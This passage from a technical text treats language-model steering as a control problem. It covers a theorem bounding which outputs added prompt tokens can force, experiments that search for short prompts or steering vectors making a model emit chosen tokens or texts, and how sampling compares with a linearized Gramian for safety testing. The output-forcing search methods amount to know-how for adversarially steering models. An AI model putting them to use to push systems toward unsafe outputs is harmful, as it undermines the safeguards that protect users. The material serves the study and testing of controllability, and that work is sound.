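Their theorem concerns a text that stays fixed while someone adds k prompt tokens. At each fixed token, the attention output has one part that comes from the fixed text and another that comes from the prompt. If the first part is partly perpendicular to the desired output, the prompt has to cancel that component. The desired output is unreachable if the component is longer than kγ, where

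γ = e^α σ_v M / g

These symbols differ from those in *GenCtrl*. α is an upper limit on the attention score between a fixed token and a prompt token, σ_v is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector, and M is the length of the longest prompt-token vector. g is the sum of e^score over the attention scores within the fixed text, so it is larger when the fixed text receives more of the attention.

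Suppose α is 1, σ_v times M is 2, and g is 20. Then γ is 0.27, and if the perpendicular component has a length of 3, no prompt of 11 or fewer tokens can work. If α is 5, γ rises to 14.8 and the theorem doesn't rule out even a one-token prompt. Because γ grows exponentially with α, the theorem may exclude very little in practice. It also covers only one layer, and an output that it doesn't exclude may still be unreachable.

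In their main experiment, Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for up to ten tokens to place in front of each that would make a target token the model's most likely next token. The 97% success rate reported earlier was for the word that actually came next in the passage. For the 75 tokens that the model originally considered most likely, the success rate was at least 85%. When they drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, the search succeeded for 46% of them in Falcon-7b. Among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens did not generally need longer prompts than likely ones, and some of the least likely needed four or fewer added tokens.

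A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it's unreachable, because a better search might succeed. Sampling can show that an output is rare under the chosen inputs, but not that no input produces it. Sampling suits questions about ordinary use, while search is better for finding out what a determined user could do.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) also applied search to steering, optimizing a separate vector for each of many given texts. For every text, it found a vector that made a large model reproduce at least 99% of the tokens. Longer texts were harder to reproduce, and random strings of tokens were harder than natural sentences, although even they were recovered well. The vectors were difficult to find, and the paper gives no guarantee that they are useful for anything beyond a single text.

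So if an engineer may use any vector, testing reachability is almost as uninformative as the rank test was for a model that accepts input at every layer.

### Sampling compared with the Gramian

The controllability Gramian and a sampled reachable set answer different questions, and they need different access to the model.

| | Gramian | Sampled reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | activations and gradients | inputs and outputs |
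| Main assumption | deviations small enough for a linear approximation | random draws from fixed distributions |
| Typical cost | one backward pass per prompt for one readout | 104 runs for one opening, 12,444 for 61 openings |
| Result | least energy and how to divide it among layers | outputs that occur and the inputs that produced them |
| Main blind spot | basins beyond the linear region | rare outputs and inputs outside the sample |

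Sampling takes much more computation than the linear calculation. If each of the 12,444 conversations ran for five turns of 100 tokens, the full test would take about 6 million forward passes. Tracking several behaviors at once requires even more sampling. Two independent scores with ten bins each make 100 combinations. If the outputs are spread evenly, each combination has a probability of 1%, and the number of runs per opening rises from 104 to 757. Six such scores would take about 17 million runs per opening. Related behaviors need fewer combinations because many never occur, but *GenCtrl* still describes complex sets of outputs as an open problem. Adding a readout to the linear calculation takes only one more backward pass.

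Sampling is more reliable than linearization where the model is strongly nonlinear. In the earlier example with two basins, the linearization wrongly predicted that the effect of a single push of 1.1 would fade. If researchers instead drew 104 single pushes evenly between 0 and 2, about half would move the state into the other basin and leave it there. The smallest successful push would typically be about 1.02, so an energy of 1.04 is enough. But five pushes of 0.243 needed an energy of only 0.30, which a sample of single pushes would miss. Sampling gives an upper limit on the least energy but doesn't show how far below it the true minimum lies.

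*Controllable AI* describes a result from system identification that a model fitted to data collected without feedback can be very poor in the range where a feedback controller will operate, even if its prediction errors look small. A Gramian built from unsteered activations could have this problem. Researchers can avoid it by sampling the language model with the controller running, but they have to sample again whenever they change the controller.

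An engineer can use the linear calculation to choose the layers and a starting strength, then test that choice by sampling. This takes far fewer runs than mapping everything the model can reach. The only outcome to test for is an unsafe response, so N is 1 and the formula gives 59 runs. If none of 59 randomly drawn prompts leads to an unsafe response, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5% for prompts drawn the same way.
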